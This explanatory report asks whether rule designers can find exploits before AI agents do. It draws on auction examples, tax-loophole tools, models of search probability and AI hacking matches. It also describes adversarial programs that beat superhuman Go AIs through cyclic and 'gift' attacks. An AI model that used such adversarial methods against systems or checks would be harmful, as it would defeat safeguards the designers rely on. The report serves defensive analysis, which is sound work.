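# Can mechanism designers match the search power of AI participants?

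## Mechanisms, exploits and the case for testing before launch

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who will use them to their own advantage. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions, such as bids, into outcomes and payments. Auctions and tax codes are both mechanisms. The designer wants the rules to produce a certain result, such as revenue or an allocation that gives each item to the person who values it most. The designer cannot dictate what participants do, and so looks for rules under which their self-interest produces that result.

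In practice this is hard, partly because real designs have unusual aims. As Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman note in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012), the US government wanted its sale of radio spectrum licences to speed up the use of new technologies and place some licences with minority-owned and women-owned companies. Textbook auctions are not designed for aims like these, and several countries had a series of setbacks before their spectrum auctions worked.

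Participants search the rules for loopholes, as tax advisers do for a living. This search has been slow and expensive, which partly protected designers. An AI agent, a program that plans and takes actions on its user's behalf, can try far more combinations of rules and moves than a human adviser, including some the designer never considered. The testing argument, which is more demanding than it looks, is that designers can run equally strong agents against the rules before launch, learn what participants would exploit, and fix it in time.

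### A two-unit auction

A seller offers two identical units. Buyers submit a separate bid for each unit they want, and the two highest bids win. Winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit they win. Buyer A values each unit at 10. Buyer B wants only one unit and values it at *b*, a number between 0 and 10. These are private values, meaning that each participant knows what an outcome is worth to them but the designer does not.

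If both buyers bid honestly, A submits two bids of 10 and B submits one bid of *b*. A wins both units, B's losing bid sets the price, and A earns 20 − 2*b*. If A instead bids for only one unit, each buyer wins one. No losing bid remains, so the price is 0 and A earns 10. The switch changes A's profit by 10 − (20 − 2*b*), or 2*b* − 10, so A gains from it only when *b* exceeds 5.

| *b* | A's profit, honest | A's profit, one bid | A's gain | Revenue, honest | Revenue, one bid |
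|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0 |

If *b* = 6 and A bids honestly, it pays 12 for two units worth 20, a profit of 8. If A gives up the second unit, it gets the first for free and earns 10. B also gains, because it gets a unit worth 6 for free. The seller loses its entire revenue of 12. The outcome is also inefficient, since the two units are worth 20 if A holds both but only 16 if A and B hold one each.

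A's best response is its most profitable strategy, given the rules and what the others do. If B bids honestly, A's best response is the single bid when *b* = 6 and honest bidding when *b* = 4. A strategy's regret is how much less profit it makes than the best response. Here, A's regret for bidding honestly is 2*b* − 10 when *b* is above 5 and zero otherwise. Zero regret means that honesty is optimal. B's regret for bidding honestly is always zero, because a buyer who wants one unit never sets the price it pays when it wins.

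A will rarely know *b* exactly, but it will have some idea of what B is likely to pay. If A expects *b* to average more than 5, it does better on average by dropping its second bid than by bidding honestly. Whether the rule is safe or ruinous therefore depends on the buyers.

An exploit is a strategy that the rules allow, that profits a participant and that defeats the designer's purpose. A's single bid meets all three conditions when *b* = 6. Nobody has lied about anything or broken a rule, and the seller has no ground for complaint. (Where a mechanism runs as software, the word also covers the use of a flaw in the code.)

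### Estimating a game by simulation

The auction above is small enough to solve with a pencil. For larger mechanisms researchers turn to empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates a game's payoffs by simulating chosen strategies against each other and then solves the estimated game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey some twenty years of this work, much of it on auctions and financial markets. With *b* fixed at 6, an analyst would apply it to the two-unit auction like this:

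1. Choose a few strategies for each buyer. Suppose A may bid 10 for each unit or shade its bids to 9 for each unit, and B bids its value.
2. Simulate the auction for every combination of strategies. Where private values or strategies involve chance, each combination needs many runs.
3. Average the results into a table of estimated payoffs. This table is the empirical game.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no buyer gains by switching alone. A earns 8 whether it bids 10 or 9, so honest bidding is an equilibrium and A's regret looks like zero.
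5. Search outside the table for a strategy that does better against this equilibrium. The search turns up the single bid, which earns A 10.
6. Add the new strategy to the table, and repeat from the second step until the search finds no deviation worth having or the budget runs out.

On the second pass, A bids for one unit, B still does best by bidding its value, and the simulated seller collects nothing. The seller learns this from a pre-launch test, which is a search for exploits run by or for the designer before the rules take effect.

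The fifth step, the search for new strategies, matters most. In early studies the analyst supplied the strategies by hand. Later studies automated the search. The now-dominant approach, policy-space response oracles, trains a new strategy each round using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and reward. The argument for testing depends on how well today's strong AI agents can carry out this search.

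A test's conclusions depend on which strategies the search adds to the table. Adding alternatives can raise the measured regret of a given set of strategies but never lower it, so the figure in the table is a lower bound on the true regret, sampling error aside. In a small example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders buy three goods in sequence, and each bids 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next good would add to the value of its holdings. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, the only equilibrium without randomising has everyone bidding 30 per cent, the lowest option. The table cannot show whether bidding 20 per cent would earn a bidder more, because the simulations did not include that option.

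More rounds do not guarantee steady progress either. The survey gives a game with four strategies in which adding them one at a time produces solutions with true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and then 0. An analyst who stopped after the third round would have a worse solution than after the first, and could not tell this from the table. The survey acknowledges that researchers lack strong theoretical results connecting the solution of the restricted game to that of the full game, except in the limit, and that confidence generally rests on experiments. The simulator is also only a model of the real situation.

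### The designer moves first

Vorobeychik and colleagues model the designer and participants as players in a two-stage game. The designer picks a rule from a set of allowable rules, then the participants observe it and choose their actions. For each candidate rule, the designer works out how participants would respond, scores the resulting outcome against its own aim, and keeps the rule with the best score. When there are too many candidates to try them all, an optimisation algorithm picks which to try next. Vorobeychik and colleagues assume that the designer knows how private values are distributed across possible participants, but not the values of the actual participants.

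The seller in the two-unit auction can set a minimum price *r* per unit. If A then drops its second bid, A and B each pay *r*, so A earns 10 − *r* instead of 10. With *b* = 6, honest bidding still earns A 8. If the minimum is 1, the exploit still works, because A earns 9 by withholding. Raising the minimum to 3 removes the exploit, since withholding would earn A only 7, and the seller's revenue returns to 12. A seller who knew A's value would set the minimum at 10, but one who doesn't know it risks leaving units unsold if the minimum is too high, and so has a reason to keep it low.

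The seller has the advantage of choosing the game that everybody else must play. Once it has published the rule, though, the buyers need to respond only to that rule, and they can take as much time as the sale allows. The seller also has more to work out, because it has to predict the response to every rule it considers, while a buyer has to find just one good response to one rule. The computation this takes the seller grows quickly with the size of the game.

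A designer does not need to eliminate every departure from honesty. Vorobeychik and colleagues study an auction between two people who both want a shared good, in which the higher bidder wins and compensates the loser. Private values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Among the rules they allow, honest bidding is an equilibrium only if the winner pays the loser a third of the winner's own bid. Under that rule, the winner's expected profit exceeds the loser's by 2/9. If the winner instead pays the loser the full amount of the loser's bid, a bidder with value *t* bids *t*/3 + 1/6, which is not honest, but the gap shrinks to 1/9. This rule is better for a designer who wants a fair division, and their automated search found it without being given the algebra. Bidders who misstate their values under this rule are not exploiting it, because it still achieves the designer's purpose.

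The approach worked because the designer was tuning two numbers in a fixed formula, for two players with simple payoffs. The paper defends this setup as realistic, arguing that policy-makers adjust tax rates more often than they overhaul tax systems. That may be true, but the loopholes that worry people in tax law come mostly from the wording of provisions and from how provisions combine, and the designer has no short list of numbers to tune for those.

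### Schneier's forecast

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, applied the testing argument to laws in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, which is close to what "exploit" means here. He describes the tax code as code in a fairly literal sense, since it takes a year's financial information as input and returns an amount owed. It also has bugs, and attorneys and accountants go through it line by line looking for those that save their clients money.

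Schneier argues that a software company could run a flaw-finding AI on its own program before release and patch everything it finds. New programs would then be secure against that kind of search, but old ones, many of which nobody can patch any more, would be vulnerable to attackers with the same tool. He expects the same for legislation. A legislator, watchdog group or newspaper could run a bill through an AI and publish the loopholes before the vote. During the transition, the danger comes from existing laws, which nobody tested this way. In the long run, he expects the defence to prevail.

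The long-run claim depends on fixes lasting. Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on Schneier on Security, that when a defender finds and patches a flaw, attackers lose it permanently. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until somebody patches it. Searching by both sides should therefore reduce the number of flaws left.

Events in software since then lend him some support. In a post of 14 September 2026, listed under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026), he cites the unprecedented number of patches that vendors are issuing as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicts that discoveries will keep rising and then fall as flaws run out, but admits that nobody knows how high the number will go or how fast it will drop. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) discusses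 a model from the AI company Anthropic that found hundreds of flaws in complex software. There he repeats that defenders will eventually have the advantage, and adds that such models should be about as good at finding new tax loopholes. An essay he wrote with a co-author a month earlier, Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), is more guarded. They expect neither side to have a permanent advantage and argue that the outcome depends on how easily people can find, verify and patch each sort of flaw.

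The analogy with law is weaker on that last condition. In an essay collected under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "patching"*, Schneier notes that software vendors can patch in days, while a country generally needs years to amend its tax code, with lobbyists pressing legislators to leave the loophole alone. Authorities do sometimes move fast. After a 2017 US law capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, taxpayers tried to prepay their 2018 bills in 2017. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, ruled before the end of the year that in most cases they could not, but this did not require a vote in Congress.

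In the Belfer Center essay, Schneier holds that any system of rules will always contain ambiguities or inconsistencies that people can exploit, but also that the defence wins in the end. Both can be true only if the defence can win while some exploits remain, for instance because they are rare or do too little harm to matter much. For tax law, his forecast also requires that each new statute, once tested, adds fewer loopholes than the authorities close in the meantime. He supports this with an argument from software but gives no evidence from law, and such evidence could hardly have existed in 2021.

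### Shelter Check

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022), by a tax lawyer and two computer scientists, offers a more concrete version of the proposal. It describes a tool that would read American tax law and look for combinations of provisions that cut someone's tax. Congressional aides would use it to check draft bills, judges' clerks to check draft opinions, and IRS attorneys to check draft rulings. If the tool flagged a scheme and human experts found it plausible, the drafters would change the wording before the text took effect.

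One of their worked examples shows how harmless an exploitable rule can look. In 1974 the IRS ruled on a company that had exchanged some of its own stock for 80 per cent of another company's stock. It held that the first company's "basis" in the shares it received, meaning the cost that tax law recognises, was zero. A low basis normally hurts the taxpayer, because it makes the taxable gain on a later sale larger. Decades later the accounting firm PwC found a way to use the ruling to avoid tax. American companies had cash in foreign subsidiaries and would owe tax if they brought it home as dividends. They would also owe tax if the foreign subsidiary bought American property with it, but the law measured that tax by the property's basis. So the foreign subsidiary would give its own stock and the cash to a new American subsidiary in return for that subsidiary's stock. PwC said that under the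 1974 ruling this stock had a basis of zero, so the tax was zero too. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the scheme had come to light. One sentence in the 1974 ruling, limiting it to swaps in which the company contributed only its own stock, would have blocked the scheme.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues expect a court to strike down schemes like PwC's, but another scheme they discuss survived in court. Since the 1970s Congress had exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions, and in 1997 it created Roth retirement accounts, in which savings grow tax-free. Business owners had their Roth accounts own such export companies, then had their businesses pay those companies deductible commissions. The IRS objected, but a federal appeals court sided with the taxpayers because Congress had plainly enacted both provisions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that if staff had checked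 the 1997 bill against existing law, Congress could have barred the combination in the bill's text.

The proposal also explains why new rules are easier to defend than old ones. Suppose there are 100,000 existing authorities (statutes, regulations, rulings and cases) and every scheme combines exactly two. Checking one new authority against the rest takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking all the existing ones against each other takes 4,999,950,000. Drafters can run the small check, but the large one favours whoever has the most computing power, which the proposal suggests is the big accounting and law firms rather than the IRS or university researchers. This puts a rough number on Schneier's dangerous transition, but it assumes that schemes need no more than two parts, and PwC's already needed three (a ruling, a statute and a newly created company).

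Two of their judgments apply to mechanisms in general. First, they would accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer real schemes, because tax lawyers are good at judging whether a scheme is plausible but bad at foreseeing it. Second, they do not rely on the government finding schemes before private firms do. Their one immediate policy request is a rule requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the general public, so that the treasury at least learns of schemes that private firms find first.

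When they wrote, the software did not exist, or its owners were keeping it secret. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) later described a tax strategy produced by an OpenAI model. The paper's authors believe it is the first tax strategy from a language model to be publicly disclosed, though it would probably lose in court.

### Four premises

Schneier's forecast and the Shelter Check proposal share a structure. Both conclude that a designer can find and fix, before launch, what participants would otherwise exploit, and this conclusion depends on four premises.

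- Access: the designer can run agents as strong as the participants'.
- Coverage: those agents find what the participants will find.
- Information: the designer can give its agents what the participants know.
- Durability: the fixes still suffice after the designer publishes the rules.

Each of them can fail while the others hold. Access fails, for example, if the seller in the two-unit auction can afford only an agent that varies the price it bids, while A's agent also varies how many units it bids for. The seller's agent will then find that shading the bid from 10 to 9 gains nothing, and will never try bidding for a single unit.

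Coverage, as a quantity, is the share of participants' eventual exploits that the designer finds first. Giving both sides the same agent doesn't guarantee that this share is close to one. When only two units are for sale, there are few bidding plans, and any competent search will try them all. But no search will try every plan in a sale of a hundred lots over several rounds, and two runs of the same agent may well try different ones.

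The information premise concerns *b*. Suppose the seller's best guess is that B will pay 4. The seller runs a flawless test at that value, finds that A earns 12 from honesty and 10 from the single bid, and concludes that the rules are sound. But A has dealt with B for years and knows that the figure is 6. The seller's agent was strong enough and its search was complete, but it searched a game with the wrong value of *b*.

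Now suppose the seller knows everything at launch, including that *b* = 6, and sets the minimum price of 3 that removes the exploit. A then gains 2*b* − 13 by withholding, which is negative as long as *b* is below 6.5. A year later B's business has grown and *b* is 8. Honest bidding now earns A 4 and the single bid earns it 7, so the fix has stopped working even though the rules have not changed. Durability also depends on what participants learn from the published rules and what stronger agents later find in them. It also presupposes that somebody made the fix, and Schneier notes that exposing a loophole in a bill only brings it into the debate and does not close it.

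Shelter Check does well on information because tax law is public and the tool needs no tax returns. The paper expresses concern about access, and its reporting rule is designed for the case in which access fails. Schneier's forecast relies on durability, for which his strongest evidence comes from software and his weakest from legislation.

### What counts as matching

Whether designers can "match" AI participants depends on what has to be equal. One reading is equal means, where the designer has the same agents as the participants and as much computing power to run them. This is the access premise plus a budget. People usually have this reading in mind when they propose a test, and it is the easiest to check because it depends on purchases and contracts. But a party's search power, meaning its chance of finding the exploits that exist, also depends on its time and information, so equal means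 do not guarantee equal search power.

A stricter reading, equal finds, requires the designer to discover before launch every exploit that participants will discover afterwards. This takes coverage and information as well as access, and it is difficult to verify because the designer cannot count the exploits it has missed. Even high coverage could mislead, because a designer who finds nine exploits out of ten may miss one that does more damage than the other nine combined.

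The sense of "match" closest to what a designer cares about is keeping exploit profits below the level that matters to it. A designer can do this without finding every exploit that participants find, if the ones it misses are small. It can also do this with less search power than participants have, if the rules leave little to gain. Game theory describes such a limit on profit as an ε-equilibrium, in which no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. A designer could test until the largest gain from deviating that it can find falls below a chosen ε.

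Choosing that amount takes care, because an exploit that gains a participant little can lose the designer a lot. If *b* is 5.1, A gains only 0.2 by dropping its second bid, so a seller who had decided to ignore exploits worth less than 0.5 to the buyer would let it pass. If A uses it, revenue falls from 10.2 to zero. A human bidder might not bother to work out the trick for 0.2, but an agent that can search with almost no effort has no such reason to leave it alone. The seller would do better to set its limit on lost revenue, which the same simulation measures, and work back from there to the profit it can tolerate.

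## Why equal effort does not find the same exploits

Suppose a seller and its buyers run the same agent on the same auction rules for the same number of hours. Unless the mechanism is small enough for both searches to finish, what each search finds will depend partly on chance, so the two sides will end up with different lists of exploits.

A rough calculation made for this report, not a published result, shows how different the lists can be. Its main assumption, which is standard in research on software reliability, is that every hour of search has the same chance of finding a given flaw.

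### The chance of a miss

Take a single exploit, and let λ be the rate at which a search finds it per unit of effort. If λ is 0.01 per hour, finding the exploit takes 100 hours on average, and a search of *t* hours misses it with probability e^(−λ*t*). The designer spends effort *D* before launch and the participants spend effort *P* afterwards. The chance that the participants find the exploit and the designer does not is then

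e^(−λ*D*) × (1 − e^(−λ*P*)).

This rests on four assumptions. Both sides find the exploit at the same rate λ. Their searches are independent, so the designer's luck doesn't affect the participants' luck. The designer fixes everything it finds, and the fixes work. The pool of exploits stays the same between the test and the participants' search.

If both sides put in equal effort, each has the same chance *x* of missing the exploit. The formula for the chance that only the participants find it becomes *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The designer therefore does worst when each side has an even chance of finding the exploit. Out of 100 such exploits, the participants find 50 on average, and the designer misses 25 of those. The expected number missed by the designer but found by the participants cannot exceed 25 at any level of equal effort, even if some exploits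 are harder to find than others, because each exploit adds at most 1/4 to the total.

If the designer puts in *k* times the participants' effort, and *x* is the participants' chance of a miss, the formula is *x*^*k* × (1 − *x*). Its maximum is (*k*/(*k* + 1))^*k* / (*k* + 1), at *x* = *k*/(*k* + 1). For large *k* this is close to 1/(e(*k* + 1)), where e is about 2.718. The approximation is poor at *k* = 1, where it gives 0.18 instead of 0.25, and good from about *k* = 10.

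| Designer's effort relative to participants' | Peak chance per exploit | Expected misses among 100 exploits | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.035 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.37 | 31% |

A "miss" is an exploit that the participants find and the designer does not. The last column matters most if a single exploit can ruin the sale, as buyer A's single bid did. Its figures rest on the further assumption that luck with one exploit is unrelated to luck with the next. Even a designer who puts in a hundred times the participants' effort can face a 31 per cent chance of at least one miss.

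Under these assumptions, coverage for exploits of equal difficulty is 1 − e^(−λ*D*), which does not depend on *P*. The participants' budget affects how many exploits they find, but not what share of them the designer already had. Matching that budget is therefore the wrong target, because coverage depends on how long the designer searches compared with how long the exploits take to find. The designer does not know how long they take to find.

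### Anderson's attacker and defender

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used the same arithmetic in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester an average of a billion hours to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to find Paddy's bug before Paddy uses it, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. After a year, Anderson writes, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's is only 10 per cent.

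These results do not follow from the inputs. With a million bugs at a billion hours each, a tester finds one bug per thousand hours, so Brian's 10 million hours yield about 10,000 bugs. That is 1 per cent of the pool, which gives him about a 1 per cent chance of having found Paddy's bug. Finding as many bugs as Anderson printed would take 100 million hours. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in the third edition of his textbook, retells the story with 100 million hours for the defender and 10,000 for the attacker. It correctly states that the attacker then finds 10 bugs and the defender 100,000, and that the defender has a 10 per cent chance of having found any given one of the attacker's bugs. The error in the original made Anderson's case look weaker than it was. He also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but on the original inputs the chance by then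 is only about 10 per cent.

Brian outspends Paddy by 10,000 to 1 and has a coverage of 1 per cent. His advantage in effort is enormous, but his search is tiny compared with the billion hours that each bug takes. Brian also has to get his finds fixed, and Anderson expects the vendor to start ignoring his reports because there are so many. (Anderson lists some ways out of the trap, such as a single fix that removes a whole family of bugs.)

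A million exploits would be an absurd number for most auctions, but it is harder to judge for a tax code. The Shelter Check proposal counted about five billion pairs of legal authorities, so a million schemes would be one for every 5,000 pairs.

Assuming that both sides search equally well also tends to overstate the designer's search power. Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that a vendor's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a system after its release. If the designer's hours are half as productive as the participants', putting in ten times as many hours gives the designer only five times as much effective search. The designer also doesn't control how much effort the participants make. In the early 1990s, when Sky TV scrambled the channel that carried *Star Trek*, students in Germany lost legal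 access to the programme and put a great deal of work into breaking the encryption.

### When both sides search harder

Cheap agents will increase the effort of both designers and participants. We can use Anderson's original numbers to see what happens if Paddy and Brian multiply their hours by the same factor.

| Effort, both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian missed each | Bugs only Paddy has |
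|---|---|---|---|
| as in the story | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| × 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| × 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| × 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Brian's position gets much worse before it becomes almost perfect, even though the ratio between them never changes. At first Paddy finds more bugs while Brian's coverage is still low. Later Brian has found nearly all the bugs, including almost any that Paddy discovers. Schneier similarly forecasts a dangerous transition followed by a win for the defence.

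Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reach this result with a slightly different model. They count "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the system, and measure the attacker's effort *A* and the defender's effort *D* so that one unit yields one expected find. The attacker's expected number of zero days is then

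min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first factor is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With equal effort, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks at *N*/4, the same quarter as before, when each side has found half the flaws. It falls to zero once the defender has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line that a larger one would fill. They assume that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that finds grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, but they argue that the basic mechanism still holds with correlated finds and diminishing returns.

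Their result shows that the risk must fall eventually, but how soon depends on how widely the flaws differ in difficulty. The evidence from software is discouraging for designers. If all bugs were equally hard to find, a program's failure rate would drop exponentially as testers removed them. In large systems it drops much more slowly, because testers remove the easy bugs first and harder ones always remain. The rate is roughly *K*/*t*, where *t* is the testing done so far and *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Anderson traces this finding to a 1985 study of IBM mainframe software and says that later studies confirmed it.

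That law also gives a rough estimate (again not Anderson's) of how many exploits the participants find that the designer missed. After the designer has put in effort *D* and the participants *p*, the participants find exploits new to both sides at a rate of *K*/(*D* + *p*). By the time the participants' effort reaches *P*, they have found a total of *K* × ln(1 + *P*/*D*). At equal effort the total is *K* ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, however much effort that is. If both sides double their effort, the designer catches more of the easy exploits, but the participants reach harder ones, and the two effects cancel. At equal effort, the total falls only when the search is long enough to exhaust even the hardest exploits, at which point the *K*/*t* law no longer holds. Before then, the designer can reduce the total only by putting in more effort than the participants. Ten times their effort cuts it to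 about 0.10*K*, a seventh of the total at equal effort.

So there may be a long plateau between the rise and the fall. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which found that discovery used up the supply of flaws very slowly, if at all. But the searchers were human, and this was some twenty years ago. AI agents may be fast enough to get past the plateau in some systems, as Schneier expects.

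The pool of exploits may also refill. Vendors keep adding code, and Anderson describes a rough equilibrium in which each release brings enough new bugs to offset the fixes since the last one. Suppose that 100 new exploits appear in a year, all in rules already in force, and that both sides search continuously with equal effort. Each side is equally likely to find a given exploit first, so the participants find 50 of them before the designer does. If both sides increase their effort equally, they find each exploit sooner, but the participants still find 50 first. If the designer puts in ten times as much effort as the participants, they still find about nine first.

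An auction that runs once under fixed rules has a fixed pool of exploits, but a tax code's pool can grow because every new legal authority can combine with 100,000 old ones. Shelter Check proposes testing each amendment before it takes effect. This gives the designer a head start on that amendment, and the rise and fall then apply to each amendment separately.

### When both sides run the same model

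So far we have assumed that the two searches are independent. They probably aren't if the designer and the participants use the same AI model, because exploits that are easy for one copy to find are easy for the other. This overlap helps the designer, but if the participants use a different model, differences in which exploits are easy to find can hurt the designer.

Suppose there are 100 exploits and two models, M and N. With a given budget, M finds each of the first 50 exploits with probability 0.9 and each of the other 50 with probability 0.1. N's probabilities are reversed. Each model finds 50 exploits on average, so a benchmark that counted the exploits found would rate them equally strong.

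| Designer runs | Participants run | Participants find | Of these, designer missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 50 | 9 | 82% |
| M | N | 50 | 41 | 18% |
| M and N, half the budget each | M or N | 50 | 15 | 70% |

If every exploit were equally easy for both sides to find, the designer would miss 25 of the exploits that participants find. The designer misses only 9 when both sides use the same model, but 41 when they use different models. The 41 exceeds the earlier ceiling of 25 because that ceiling applies only when both sides find each exploit at the same rate. If the designer splits its budget between models M and N, it misses slightly more exploits when participants use M and far fewer when they use N. Splitting also raises the total number of exploits the designer finds from 50 to 70 for the same effort, since the first hours with a new model uncover more exploits than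 the last hours with the old one.

A designer might measure its coverage by running the same agent twice and checking how much the two lists overlap. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two independent runs each find 50 exploits and have 25 in common, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is correct. Two runs of M also find 50 each but have 41 in common, which gives an estimate of 61. Together they have found 59, so the designer would conclude that about two exploits remain when 41 do. The overlap between runs of one model is therefore poor evidence of how many exploits exist, though it is good evidence of what a participant with that model will find.

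The studies that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite suggest little overlap between the flaws that different human searchers find. Rescorla argued that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. The most sophisticated analysis they knew of, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, supports his view but doesn't settle the matter. Anderson also takes Rescorla's data as consistent with independent bugs. But he reports that IBM typically fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it, so customers must have found the more obvious bugs repeatedly. These findings are compatible because overlap depends on how hard a flaw is to find and how many people are looking.

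None of this evidence involves AI agents. Two AI models and outsiders have since found the same flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out money), but these cases are too few to show how often this happens. A designer needs to know how often its own agents would find the same flaws as the agents participants will use, on rules like those it is about to publish.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 against each other in 23 hacking matches. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines and 15 minutes. One agent on each team defended its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of the 46 cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3 per cent. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 per cent when success also required keeping the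 service fully available, and to 15.2 per cent when it also required keeping the attacker out. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate.

The defenders started with full administrator access, while the attackers had only a network address. Mechanism designers may not have that advantage. The experiment also does not measure coverage, because a defender could fix one flaw while the attacker came in through another. It is more relevant to the assumption that the designer fixes everything it finds. In more than half of the cases with a fix, the service lost some availability during the match, though not always because of the fix.

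Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that defenders had not yet widely adopted AI for sorting and repairing flaws. They expected AI to favour attackers in the short term. The surge of patches that Schneier described in 2026 suggests that defenders' adoption of AI, at least, is increasing.

### Go programs with a shared blind spot

The most thorough test of whether strong agents find their own weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Its millions of games against itself did not expose every weakness, which suggests that searching with an equally strong opponent is not enough to do so.

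In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not look inside the network. The adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack works because KataGo does not recognise that the ring is in danger. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games. Human experts can copy the attack, and it is easy to teach a novice to defend against it.

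KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the training games from cyclic positions, and the original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a defence of their own, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender against it. This is close to what the testing argument recommends and resembles the loop of empirical game-theoretic analysis.

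The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Search" is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. At 64, the program is already superhuman.

| Defence | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | the same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
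| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |

(The 17.5 per cent comes from only 40 games.) After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against, and deeper search made it harder to beat. But every defended version lost to some newly trained attacker. The gift attack was a different kind of exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, changing its size or the arrangement of stones inside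 it in ways that hardly matter to a human. Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

The attackers did this with much less computing power than had gone into training their victims: 6 per cent for the gift attack, 26 per cent for the ninth-round attacker and less than 5 per cent for the fresh attacker. Under the formula, a designer with a twentyfold advantage would have at most a 1.8 per cent chance of missing an exploit that its opponent finds, if their searches were independent. Either Go contains so many exploits that the designer always misses some, or the two searches were far from independent. The second explanation probably matters more, because most of the attacks belong to one family. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against a copy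 of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

The compute shares overstate the defenders' advantage, though, because most of their computing power went into learning to play Go well and little into looking for weaknesses. At first only 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games started from cyclic positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games in each round against the latest attacker. The defenders may have used no more computing power than the attackers did on the weakness itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* leaves open the possibility that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical.

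Mechanism designers can also change the rules, whereas KataGo can only get better at playing Go. A seller who discovers the single-bid trick can add a minimum price to the auction, which may block every variation of the trick, including those the seller's agents never tried.

The Go results apply most directly to how designers search. Tseng and colleagues started the fresh attacker from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet settled on the ring, rather than from the ninth-round attacker. It found a variation that nine rounds of training had not covered. *Assurance and Sustainability* similarly concludes that complex software systems become reliable only after long testing by diverse testers. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore spend some of it on agents with different training or starting points, and on people, who in this case would have seen the danger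 to the ring at a glance.

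## How much computation a full test takes

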